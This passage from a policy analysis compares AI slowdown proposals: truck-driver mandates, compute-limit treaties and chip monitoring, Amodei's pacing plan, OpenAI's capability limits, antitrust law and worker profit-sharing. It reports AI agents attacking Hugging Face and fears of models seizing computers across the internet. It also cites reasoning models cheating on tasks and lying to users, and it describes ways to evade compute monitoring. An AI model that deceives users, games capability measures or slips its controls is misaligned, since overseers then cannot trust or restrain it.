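Aviation also did not preserve every job. Airliners once carried a flight engineer, but in 1981 a presidential task force concluded, despite opposition from the pilots' union, that two pilots could safely fly the new jets without one. Regulators kept the crew they considered necessary for safety. By that standard, Khanna's rule should last only as long as self-driving trucks need drivers to be safe.

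The American Transportation Research Institute, an industry research group, put the average cost of running a truck in 2024 at $2.26 a mile. The driver accounted for $1.00 of this, or 44%, with about 80 cents going to wages and about 20 cents to benefits.

To estimate the effect of a mandate, suppose that a truck now covers 500 miles a day and its driver costs $500 a day. Federal rules generally limit a driver to 11 hours at the wheel between rest periods, but a driverless truck could cover 1,000 miles a day. Assume that the self-driving equipment and remote staff cost 30 cents a mile, and that running the truck longer saves 15 cents a mile by spreading its purchase price over more miles. The last two figures are guesses because companies publish little about them.

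| Arrangement | Cost per mile | Saving compared with today | Share of the driverless saving that the mandate removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary truck | $2.26 | – | – |
| Self-driving truck without a driver | $1.41 | $0.85 | – |
| Driver required, today's limits on hours | $2.56 | –$0.30 | 135% |
| Driver required but may rest while the truck drives, same daily pay | $1.91 | $0.35 | 59% |
| The same, with 50% more daily pay | $2.16 | $0.10 | 88% |

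Under today's limits on hours, a mandatory driver adds $1.15 a mile, or $276 on the 240-mile trip from Dallas to Houston. The haulage company would pay for both the driver and the equipment, so it would lose money by buying the truck, and a mandate in this form would come close to a ban. Fewer crashes and lower fuel use could offset some of the loss, but insurance premiums are only about 10 cents a mile.

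If regulators let drivers rest while the truck drives itself, the mandate adds 50 cents a mile to costs but still leaves a worthwhile saving. Each driver would also move twice as much freight a day. That fits Khanna's stated goal, in the transcript in Gigafact's *We need truck drivers on trucks*, of improving workers' productivity instead of displacing them. But half as many drivers could then move the same freight, so this milder version would protect far fewer jobs.

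Truckers' pay would depend partly on an older dispute over whether they should receive at least the minimum wage for all the time they have to be at work, including when they are not driving (Viscelli 2020, *Will Robotic Trucks Be "Sweatshops on Wheels"?*). In a self-driving truck, time not spent driving could make up most of the working day. If companies did not have to pay for it, a mandate could preserve the job but make it much worse.

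At a 2023 rally, Lindsay Dougherty of the Teamsters, the truckers' union, said of California's 500,000 commercial driving jobs, "If we lose this, we're never getting them back" (Fortune (2023)). The state legislature then passed a bill to require a human driver in self-driving trucks over 10,000 pounds (Common Dreams), but Governor Newsom vetoed it. A pro-industry article in Fortune (2023) said the bill would have "effectively banned" autonomous trucks, which seems broadly right given the calculation above. It also argued that the economy would still need truck drivers. That may be true of local deliveries, but it is hard to see why a company would buy a driverless truck for long journeys and keep paying as many drivers.

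### What older staffing rules did

Critics compare driver mandates to "featherbedding", the railway term for keeping workers whom new technology has made unnecessary (Washington Examiner's *Embracing the future*). Steam locomotives needed a fireman to tend the boiler. Diesel locomotives did not, but union agreements and some state laws kept a fireman on board for years. In 1963 a federal arbitration board let the railways remove about 90% of the firemen from freight and yard locomotives, mostly by not replacing those who left. The rules had delayed the job losses long enough for many firemen to reach retirement, but the railways had paid for work that hardly existed.

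The evidence that two-person train crews are safer is thin. In 2019 the Federal Railroad Administration dropped a plan to require them because it could not show that one-person crews were less safe. In 2024, under a different president, it adopted such a rule anyway. Unions point out that a second person can help after a breakdown, for example by walking along a train that blocks a road crossing. Supporters of crew rules also cited the 2023 derailment in East Palestine, Ohio, but that train had three people on board and derailed because of an overheated wheel bearing. From the 1980s, American freight crews shrank while accident rates fell sharply, but railways were also investing in better track and signals, so the figures do not prove that smaller crews are equally safe.

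Bans on self-service petrol are a simpler comparison. New Jersey has had one since 1949, and Oregon had one from 1951 until 2023. Both states cited fire safety, but other states allowed self-service without an obvious rise in serious fires. The bans kept attendants at work long after they had disappeared elsewhere. In a 2000 study, the economists Ronald Johnson and Charles Romeo estimated that the bans added a few cents to the price of a gallon. At four cents, a station that sells a million gallons a year collects an extra $40,000, enough to pay roughly one attendant.

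Few drivers will campaign against an extra 60 cents on a full tank, which helps explain why such a rule can last 70 years. A truck mandate would cost much more, and the companies bearing that cost can afford lobbyists. It would also raise the price of moving food and other goods, leaving less of the gain from automation to share. A five-year limit, such as Khanna once proposed, would reduce that cost and give older drivers time to retire, as the railway settlement did for firemen.

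### How much these rules slow AI

How much a rule slows automation depends on how much human time it requires. For example, an insurer whose claims handlers cost $45 an hour and settle two claims an hour pays $22.50 per claim. If an AI system settles a claim for 10 cents, full automation saves $22.40. A law that requires a four-minute human review adds $3 per claim, so the insurer keeps 87% of the saving. One reviewer can check 15 claims an hour, so the insurer can still dismiss most of its handlers. If the law instead reserves the whole task for people, the insurer loses the entire saving and has no reason to automate.

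Requiring only that a person review an AI's work therefore does little to prevent job losses. Rules that reserve tasks for people or require a human driver strongly protect the workers they cover, but most office jobs have no such protection. A company can replace its copywriters or junior programmers without having anyone check the AI's work, unless their contract or a state law forbids it.

These rules don't limit how laboratories train models, so they can slow frontier development only by reducing what employers spend on AI, which leaves the laboratories less money for chips and research. The size of this effect varies by rule. An insurer buys the same amount of AI whether or not a person checks each claim, and it may buy more if the review reassures its customers. Reserving tasks for people reduces sales more directly, but legislatures have mostly done this in fields such as medicine,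 teaching and law, and the laboratories also sell to software companies and many other businesses. Requiring human operators in self-driving trucks would mainly hurt specialist firms such as Aurora and would hardly affect OpenAI or Anthropic.

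## How other slowdown proposals differ

Human-in-the-loop rules restrict how employers use AI but don't stop laboratories from improving it. Most slowdown plans from outside the American left would restrict the development of stronger models and let employers keep using existing ones. Safety researchers and campaigners wrote the early plans. In 2026, laboratory staff added their own, followed by the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI. All these groups worry more about losing control of AI than about losing jobs.

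### From an open letter to a draft treaty

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. The signers, who included Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, wanted the laboratories to spend the time writing shared safety rules for outside experts to audit. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. No major laboratory paused, and no government imposed a moratorium.

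Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says a pause "made little sense back then" because the models were too weak to deceive people or act on their own. He compares studying them to learn about dangerous AI with studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. That is a fair point about laboratory research, but legislators could also have used the six months to begin writing rules, which did not require a dangerous model.

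In October 2025, tens of thousands of people signed a second statement, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers would do it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supported it. The signatories did not say who would enforce the ban or how to measure the consensus. Sanders and Casar adopted the ban in their bill but made it permanent, dropping both conditions.

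A month later, four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley filled in the missing details. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty with two limits on training, both counted in arithmetic operations:

- Nobody may train a model with more than 10^24 operations.
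- Between 10^22 and 10^24 operations, a developer needs approval and inspectors monitor the run.

The upper limit is a tenth of the threshold in the Sanders and Casar bill, and developers exceeded that limit some time ago. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train. The treaty would let people keep using such models but ban training new ones on that scale. It would also restrict research into better training methods. The treaty would last until developers could build superintelligence safely, which its drafters think might take decades.

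The United States and China would lead an executive council, and other countries would join over time. Members would use sanctions, visa bans and export controls on chips to pressure countries that stayed out. If that failed, they would "disrupt" dangerous projects. The drafters insist on worldwide coverage because they estimate that an American pause alone would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries without wider enforcement would probably gain a couple of years.

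### How inspectors would verify compute limits

Rival governments will accept a limit on training only if each can check that the other is keeping to it. They could do this by tracking chips, because a few factories produce nearly all of the advanced ones and a frontier training run needs tens of thousands. Under the draft treaty, governments would first find the existing chips by combining sales records, electricity use, intelligence reports and surprise inspections. They would then follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. Inspectors would check whether the chips there were training a new model or only running an existing one, at first in person and later with tamper-resistant devices on the chips.

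Clusters more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would be allowed only at monitored sites. If each chip completes 400 trillion useful operations a second, 16 of them need 18 days to reach 10^22 operations and about five years to reach 10^24. A secret project using a cluster of that size would therefore be impractically slow, at least with present methods.

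Better methods would change this. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper by one of the treaty's drafters, cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. At the slowest rate, a result that takes the small cluster five years today could take it under seven months after two years of progress. At the fastest, it could take a month after one year. The treaty therefore restricts research as well as chips. Governments would have to tell scientists what they may not study, and check compliance by interviewing them and protecting whistleblowers. American law has restricted nuclear weapons research in a similar way since 1946, but restrictions on AI research would affect many more people because the methods behind frontier AI also improve ordinary software.

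Developers could also link many small clusters over the internet. A thousand groups of 16 chips could in theory reach 10^24 operations in two days, although slow connections would make it take considerably longer. Barnett suggests lowering the permitted cluster size or asking internet providers to look for suspicious traffic, but both would make the monitoring more intrusive.

Military sites may be the hardest problem. A government with no secret AI project still has to prove it, and may not want a rival's inspectors inside its defence data centres. If states stopped trusting the monitoring devices, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm that the power was cut. But they would then also lose the use of existing AI, which the treaty is meant to preserve.

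### What laboratory staff and Amodei propose

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported that they asked the American government to help build tools that could slow AI development if necessary (*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They wanted an international effort and did not call for a stop or a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement (*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*). The companies could easily endorse it because it imposes no limits until governments decide to use the tools.

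Pacing means slowing capability gains to a chosen rate or limit without stopping them. The case for joint pacing is that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone", as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) put it.

Amodei's September essay went further and proposed a three-step plan. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access its employees have, so that they could check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains models. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone could verify compliance.

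He gave two reasons for changing his mind. AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, a process called recursive self-improvement, and the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face had shown how badly a group of models could behave. He feared a more capable group might, within 6 to 12 months, take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce such risks.

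David Karpf, who studies technology and politics, doubted that the industry could restrain itself. Amodei had compared his evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) replied that banks listen to supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties. He also argued that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's initial public offering.

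Amodei (2026) answered part of this criticism on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out principles for a federal law. Parekh (2026) summarises them in *AI*. Government or licensed private testers could block a model's release or its training. Developers would have to stop at capability thresholds until their safety and security had improved to match. They would also have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days for this "speed limit".

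This is much stricter than the framework Anthropic published in June, which had no waiting period. Amodei also opposes a broad override of state laws. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him as writing that a federal law should be mainly "a floor rather than a ceiling" and should not weaken companies' liability for harm.

Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, during which its staff may use a new model for safety and security work but not for making later models more capable. Amodei said the period could lengthen, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). For the laboratory in the earlier example, which finishes a model every 180 days and needs each one to start the next, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by 8%, while a 90-day wait lengthens it by 50%. Anthropic also postponed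 the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse. Parekh notes that Amodei calls these measures experiments, so the company can drop them at any time.

### OpenAI's capability limits and Kaplan's reply

On the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a laboratory would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported that the first limit would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do. Altman and Brockman did not say where that limit should be, who would check compliance or what would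 happen to a laboratory that ignored it.

They suggest measuring capability by perplexity. At each point in a text, a language model assigns a probability to every word that might come next. If it always gives the correct word a probability of one in eight, its perplexity is 8, as though it were choosing at random among eight words. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of this number, called the loss, which here is about 2.1. Better models have lower perplexity, so a capability limit would set a minimum perplexity. For example, laboratories might agree not to train a model with a perplexity below 5 until they could reliably monitor models at that level. They would all have to test their models on the same text, and none of the models could have been trained on it.

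Perplexity has an advantage over the performance tests in the superintelligence bill because engineers can estimate a large model's perplexity from smaller training runs. A company would therefore have some warning before it exceeded the limit. A perplexity limit also accounts for better methods, unlike a fixed limit on the number of operations.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea on 4 December and published his company's own figures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push laboratories towards more reinforcement learning. In that later stage of training, developers reward a model for good results, such as working software or a correct proof. A laboratory that had reached the perplexity limit could use all its chips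 for this stage and make its model far better at programming without changing its official score.

Such a shift might make models less safe. Scher and colleagues observed that "reasoning" models, which developers train heavily with reinforcement learning, are especially prone to cheating on tasks and lying to users. A perplexity limit would therefore need to be combined with a limit on the later training stage or with direct tests of the finished model.

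Outsiders would also need to know how a model was made. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their compute. Outsiders could use the compute figures to tell whether a laboratory was moving chips from early training to reinforcement learning.

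### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | What it limits | What triggers the limit | What ends it | Who enforces it | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, 2023 | Training of models stronger than GPT-4 | Nothing further; immediate | At least six months | Laboratories, or governments if they refuse | All laboratories |
| Superintelligence statement, 2025 | Development of superintelligence | Nothing further; immediate | Scientific consensus on safety and public support | Not specified | Not specified |
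| Draft treaty, 2025 | Training above 10^24 operations; some research; unmonitored chips | Entry into force | Ability to build superintelligence safely | Member states, under a council led by the U.S. and China | Worldwide, as far as possible |
| Staff statement, July 2026 | Nothing yet; it seeks tools to slow AI research by AI | A later decision | Not specified | The U.S. and other governments | International |
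| Amodei's plan, September and November 2026 | Use of new models to build the next; training and release of unsafe models | A large gain in capability | 60 to 90 days for the wait; better safety for the thresholds | Federal government, with outside evaluators | U.S. first, then other democracies and, if possible, China |
| OpenAI's limits, November 2026 | Capability relative to people | An agreed threshold | Evidence of enough safeguards | Not specified | Laboratories that agree |
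| Data centre moratorium | Building and upgrading AI data centres; chip exports | Enactment | Laws on AI products, workers' gains and data centres | Departments of Energy and Commerce | U.S., plus buyers of its chips |
| Superintelligence bill | Superintelligence; training above 10^25 operations | Enactment | Ban: nothing. Pause: a staffed department with clear rules | New federal department | U.S., with a duty to seek agreements |
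| Approval before release | Sale or publication of a model | A finished model | The regulator's approval | Federal regulator | U.S. market |
| Human-in-the-loop rules | Use of AI without a person | A decision or task the law covers | Usually nothing | State agencies, regulators and courts | States or countries that adopt them |

### Where the two camps differ and overlap

The proposals have very different aims. If an insurer replaced 500 claims handlers with a model already on sale, the draft treaty would permit it, and Amodei's waiting period and OpenAI's thresholds would not apply because nobody had trained a new model. Only rules on workplace use would make the insurer keep some of its staff.

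Neither human-in-the-loop laws nor release rules would prevent a laboratory from using a new, unreleased model to design its successor. Amodei's speed limit would delay this work, and the treaty would forbid it if it involved restricted research or too much training.

The conditions for ending a slowdown also differ. A model that always obeyed its instructions and could do every office job in the country might satisfy Amodei's evaluators and OpenAI's test of safeguards. Sanders would see it as a reason to keep the moratorium until Congress had protected workers and shared the profits. His conditions are political, so no laboratory can meet them by improving its models. Technical conditions are easier to state, but the laboratories know the most about the tests and have the most to gain from passing them.

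Sanders also starts from national law, which the government can enforce with subpoenas, inspections and courts. Much of the treaty covers finding and monitoring chips, because it has to work among governments that expect each other to cheat. The superintelligence bill combines the two approaches by binding American companies first and having the government negotiate with other countries afterwards.

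The proposals do share several measures. The superintelligence bill and the treaty both limit the number of operations used in training. Sanders wants the government to approve AI products, and Amodei now wants testers to be able to block them. Both men also want tighter controls on chip exports, though Amodei's aim is to hold back China, while Sanders would ban sales even to allies without comparable laws. The 2025 statement made public support a condition for lifting its ban, which is similar to the moratorium bill's requirement that local communities consent to data centres.

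Amodei has also proposed help for displaced workers. His June plan included wage insurance, tax incentives for keeping staff and possibly a universal basic income, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). But he lists these as separate policies, so development could resume before Congress had passed any of them. Scher and colleagues say that people who care mainly about mass unemployment could also support their proposed halt. This alliance would hold while AI remained unsafe but could break up once evaluators declared it safe, because many workers would still want protection.

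### The antitrust obstacle

Companies that agree to slow down together may break the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among rivals to hold back better products resembles a cartel's agreement to limit output. If three laboratories promised one another not to pass a perplexity threshold, each would save billions of dollars on training and face less pressure to cut prices. Customers could sue the laboratories for three times the amount they lost.

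Good intentions are a weak defence against an antitrust claim. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected an engineers' association's claim that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Court held that Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the engineers could not argue that competition itself was dangerous. AI laboratories that agreed to slow development would make much the same argument. Their position would be stronger if they agreed only on how to test models and each decided what to do with the results, since courts often allow shared technical standards.

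One reason to keep antitrust law strict is that firms can agree to slow a technology for their own benefit. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring for years to delay pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled the case that year. An exemption written for dangerous AI might also protect an agreement to keep out new competitors.

A company may lawfully slow down alone, as Anthropic has done with its 14-day wait, and rivals may jointly ask Congress for a law. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, seems to have had this in mind when, according to Kaplan, he suggested that laboratories could "individually" adopt common limits. But if each company adopts the same limit after its rivals have publicly promised to do so, a court may have to decide whether the companies had an agreement.

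Public support for a rival's plan is weaker evidence of an agreement. Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis backed Amodei's September plan within hours of its publication, according to Parekh. Under American law, even similar behaviour is not enough to prove a conspiracy, so anyone who challenged the companies in court would need evidence that they had agreed.

Amodei conceded in his September essay that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The Justice Department can already tell companies by letter whether it intends to challenge a planned arrangement, but customers can still sue.

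Legislation avoids most of the antitrust problem. A company that obeys a federal limit is following the law, even if all its rivals do the same. The Sanders and Casar bills therefore need no antitrust waiver, nor would Amodei's speed limit if Congress enacted it. OpenAI's limits are the most exposed to antitrust challenges because they depend on a promise among competitors.

### The closing window

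Laboratories and governments may not be able to wait until legal questions are settled. In August 2026 Barnett argued that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, even if they later decided they must. He listed 15 ways this could happen and judged five almost impossible to reverse. These were continued progress in training methods, the arrival of new kinds of AI that need less compute, and the development, public release or independent operation of catastrophically dangerous models.

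His argument depends on the difference between training a model and running one. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run it. Inspectors can find a data centre with 100,000 chips, but a server that could fit in a cupboard is much harder to find, so once a dangerous model exists, governments have to watch small machines as well as large ones.

A government that orders a company to delete a model cannot prove to a rival that no copy remains, because the weights of even the largest published models take up about one terabyte and fit on a cheap portable drive. This is a serious problem for the superintelligence bill, since destroying a model might satisfy an American court but not China. The pause on training therefore matters more than the power to destroy models.

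Models that can do AI research would make restraint even harder. The treaty's research limits depend on so few people being able to advance the frontier that governments could identify and interview them. If copies of a model could do the same work on a hidden cluster, monitoring researchers would achieve much less. Amodei says that AI's growing role in research has driven most of the recent acceleration, so monitoring researchers may already be getting less effective.

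Barnett argues that because nobody can identify the point of no return in advance, governments should act early, with measures that impose little burden now. They could track chips and develop ways to monitor them without yet limiting anyone's training. He adds that a government needs much the same equipment to steer or slow AI as to halt it, so Khanna's preference for steering is no reason to delay monitoring.

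The weakness of this reasoning is that it can justify acting early at any date, since the point of no return is always unknown. It also omits the risks of the monitoring, which would give governments detailed knowledge of who uses powerful computers and for what. If training methods keep improving at the rates Barnett cites, tracking chips will preserve the option for only a few years unless governments also restrict research, a far more drastic step. His case for registering chips now is therefore much stronger than his case for adopting the whole treaty now.

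The worker-centred bills would only partly help with this. A construction halt would limit the number of chips in the United States, and the export ban would slow their spread abroad. But the moratorium bill's quarterly reports would not include the number of chips at each site. Adding that figure would cost data centre owners almost nothing, and a later government could use the record to decide where to send inspectors.

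## Sharing the gains at work: bargaining, profit shares and shorter weeks

Slowing AI development delays its gains but doesn't determine who gets them. Employers usually get them first because they buy the software and set the hours. Some of the American proposals would therefore require employers to share part of the gains directly with workers.

The insurer in the earlier example saves 80 hours a week when its ten claims handlers use an AI assistant. At $45 an hour, that is worth $3,600 a week, before the cost of the assistant. The insurer could dismiss two handlers and raise the pay of the other eight by 25%, which would use up the whole saving. It could also dismiss the two, book the $3,600 as profit and pay a fixed share of profits to the remaining eight. A 20% share would give each of them $90 a week, and less in a bad year. Or it could keep all ten and cut their week from 40 hours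 to 32 at the same weekly pay.

Only the shorter week keeps all ten jobs, but it leaves the insurer no money to pay for the assistant. A company that must give its workers the entire gain has no reason to buy the technology, so a workable scheme has to split the gain between them.

### Whether pay has fallen behind productivity

Sanders and Mark Takano, a California Democrat who sponsors the 32-hour bill in the House, say that employers kept most of the earlier gains, but they cite conflicting wage figures. *The Big Tech Oligarchs' War Against Workers* (2025), by Sanders's minority staff on the Senate HELP Committee, reports that since 1973 productivity has risen 150% and corporate profits more than 370%, while the average worker's real wage has fallen by nearly $30 a week. Takano's *Rep. Takano, Sen. Sanders Reintroduce 32 Hour Workweek Act* (2026) reports that wages have risen 33.7% since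 1979, while productivity has risen 93.2%.

The different starting years explain only part of this. Sanders's staff used the weekly earnings of production and nonsupervisory employees, who hold about four-fifths of private-sector jobs. Their average week has shrunk from about 37 hours to 34 since 1973, partly because more of them work part-time. Shorter hours show up in weekly earnings as lower pay, which makes this an awkward measure for a campaign to shorten the week. It also leaves out what employers spend on health insurance and pensions. Takano's numbers are close to those of the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with union ties that measures hourly pay and includes benefits. *Bernie Sanders says if AI is coming for workers, it should bring* (Sataua, 2026) also cited the institute.

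Estimates of real pay growth also depend on the price index. Between 1973 and 2025, prices rose about 7.2-fold on the consumer price index but a little under sixfold on the index that the Federal Reserve prefers. Weekly pay that rose sevenfold in dollars over that period lost 3% of its value on the first index but gained almost a fifth on the second. Economists who favour the second index point out that the consumer price index overstated housing costs before 1983.

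A gap between productivity and pay remains after these corrections, though it is smaller than Sanders describes. Anna Stansbury and Lawrence Summers found in *Productivity and Pay* (2018) that, from 1973 to 2016, each extra percentage point of productivity growth went with 0.7 to 1 point of extra growth in median pay, and 0.4 to 0.7 points for production and nonsupervisory workers. So pay still responded to productivity, but other forces held it down. If that continues, an AI boom would raise wages without closing the gap.

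The economist Dean Baker thinks Americans already know how to share productivity gains widely. In *Dealing With the AI Productivity Boom* (Baker, 2026), he notes that American productivity grew by about 3% a year from 1947 to 1973, enough to double output per hour in 24 years, and that most people's living standards also rose quickly. He credits unions, which then represented about a third of private-sector workers, and a minimum wage that Congress raised roughly in step with productivity until 1968. If Congress had kept doing so, he calculates, the minimum wage would now be close to $28 an hour, more than the median worker earns.

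Baker may be right about the unions, but American firms also faced little foreign competition in those years, and demand for factory labour was strong. The law he blames most for the unions' decline, the Taft-Hartley Act, dates from 1947, the first year of his golden age, so any damage it did was slow. Americans took nearly all of those gains as pay rather than shorter hours, and the standard week was still 40 hours in 1973, as it had been in 1947.

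### Khanna's duty to bargain

Khanna wants to restore some of that bargaining power by requiring every large company to bargain over AI. He told the Bucks County Beacon that low union membership was an obstacle, and that workers at non-union companies should have representatives who bargain for them. His example was Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange that had laid off 14% of its staff. He asked whether those workers had any say in their severance, their new jobs or the company's use of AI.

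He has not said how many employees make a company large. A Rhode Island bill for a 32-hour week exempts employers with fewer than 500 employees, according to BillTrack50's *RI H7362* (2026), and Congress could use the same threshold.

Deciding what happens when the two sides disagree would be harder. American law already obliges an employer to bargain in good faith with a union its workers have chosen, but the employer need not agree to anything. Unions win concessions mainly because they can strike. Suppose the staff of a non-union insurer elect five representatives, who ask for half the savings from a new AI system. The company could meet them, refuse, explain why, and still have fulfilled its duty. For new unions, Baker recommends a Canadian rule that lets an arbitrator set the terms of a first contract if the employer stalls. The duty Khanna proposes would need a similar rule to have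 much effect.

Khanna would also have to amend the National Labor Relations Act of 1935, which bars employers from controlling or financing workers' organisations because companies used to set up sham unions. A committee that met on company time and with company money might break that rule. In May, he expected no real AI legislation until Democrats won both chambers of Congress, which they have since done.

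### What union contracts on AI have won

Many union contracts already cover AI. The NewsGuild, which represents journalists, had between 85 and 90 contracts with explicit AI terms by July 2026, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). Its contract at Politico required management to give 60 days' notice before introducing AI tools. Reporters there used the contract to force the publisher into arbitration over its AI tools, and the arbitrator ruled for the reporters.

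Call centre workers have bargained over automated monitoring for much longer. *Federal AI legislation* (Oakford, Bivens and McNicholas, 2024) describes the Communications Workers of America's contracts with AT&T and Verizon, which limit how often managers may monitor calls and how they may use recordings to discipline staff. In 2023 hotel workers in Las Vegas won severance of $2,000 for each year of service if new technology eliminates their jobs.

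Most of these terms protect workers from AI without giving them a share of the gains. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (November 2026) also uses limits on surveillance and protection against displacement as its examples. The Center for American Progress Action Fund's *Unions Give Workers a Voice Over How AI Affects Their Jobs* adds contract terms that let workers benefit from AI's productivity gains. But a union that fears layoffs will usually bargain for job security first.

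Such contracts reach few of the people who may need them. Axios counts about 130 million American workers without a union, and Brookings calls the scarcity of unions in the occupations most exposed to AI "the great mismatch". AI is especially good at office work, while private-sector unions developed in factories, mines and transport.

Exposure to AI also weakens existing unions. A strike hurts an employer because the work stops. If an insurer's software can settle most claims during a strike by its claims handlers, the insurer can wait until they give up. Hollywood's screenwriters were in a stronger position in 2023 because the studios had no AI that could replace them. Workers may therefore do better to bargain before AI can do their jobs.

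Sanders's staff want to more than double union membership, partly by making employers recognise a union once most workers have signed cards supporting it. Doubling membership in the private sector would still leave about 88% of employees there outside a union. Even in Canada, whose laws Baker recommends, unions represent around 15% of private-sector employees.

Sectoral bargaining could cover more people. A union and a group of employers negotiate one agreement for a whole industry, so that a company that shares its gains doesn't lose customers to a rival that keeps its own. Federal law now prevents states from setting up such a system for most private employers. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* proposed in November 2026 that Congress lift this restriction for bargaining over AI.

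### Profit shares and seats on the board

Sanders's staff also proposes requiring large corporations to distribute at least 20% of their stock to employees and let employees elect at least 45% of the board.

The closest test of a compulsory scheme comes from France, where the law has required larger companies to share profits with their staff since 1967. A company owes its staff half of its profit above a 5% return on shareholders' capital, multiplied by the share of wages in value added (roughly, sales minus purchases from other companies). If that profit is €8 million and wages are 60% of value added, the staff receive €2.4 million.

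In 1990 France lowered the size threshold for mandatory profit-sharing from 100 employees to 50. Nimier-David, Sraer and Thesmar, in *The Effects of Mandatory Profit-Sharing on Workers and Firms* (2023), compared newly covered companies with unaffected ones. They found that the workers' share of income rose by 1.8 percentage points in the newly covered companies, with low-skilled employees gaining most. They found no effect on investment or productivity.

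Studies of voluntary schemes have often reported higher productivity, but well-run companies may be more likely to adopt them. The French reform avoids that problem because companies had no choice. Its results suggest that such schemes neither reduce investment, as critics expect, nor make employees work harder, as supporters expect.

However, the French formula would work badly for AI. Suppose a company replaces much of its staff, and its excess profit doubles to €16 million while wages fall from 60% to 30% of value added. The staff would still receive €2.4 million. An American version would need to drop the wage factor. No profit-sharing formula helps workers after they leave, unless the law continues their payments for a time.

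The evidence on worker directors is more discouraging. German companies with 500 to 2,000 employees must generally give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board, which appoints and oversees the managers. Before August 1994, many smaller stock corporations had to do so too. A reform that month exempted newly founded ones but kept the requirement for existing ones. *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021), by Jäger, Schoefer and Heining, compares companies founded just before and just after the reform and finds no effect on wages or on labour's share of income. Companies with worker directors invested slightly more, if anything, which is evidence against the fear that they discourage investment.

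Workers with a third of a board's seats, or even 45%, can still lose a contested vote. In Germany's largest companies they hold half, but the chair, whom shareholders can choose, breaks ties. When Khanna suggested to FedScoop that Congress could require worker representation on boards, he seemed to have the more modest aim of involving workers in decisions about adopting AI. Worker directors hear of such plans early enough to ask for retraining, but they probably cannot secure a large share of the profits.

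### How the 32-hour bill would work

Takano first introduced a 32-hour workweek bill in 2021, and Sanders followed with a Senate version in 2024. They announced a new bill in September 2026 with the support of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Takano Reintroduce Bill to Move Toward 32-Hour Workweek*.

Employers now owe most hourly workers time and a half after 40 hours. The bill would lower that threshold in steps but would not forbid longer weeks. The 2024 text, the U.S. Senate's *Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act*, starts the first step at least 180 days after enactment. Sataua says the 2026 bill has a similar phase-in.

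| Period | Weekly hours before overtime | Rise in output per hour needed, compared with a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| First year | 38 | 5.3% |
| Second year | 36 | 11.1% |
| Third year | 34 | 17.6% |
| Afterwards | 32 | 25% |

The last column assumes that weekly pay and output stay the same. Going from 40 hours to 32 cuts working time by 20%, but output per hour must rise by 25%, as it did when the claims handlers went from two claims an hour to two and a half. Employers would have about three and a half years from enactment to achieve this. That would take productivity growth of 6.6% a year, more than twice the rate of 1947 to 1973, and would leave nothing for raises.

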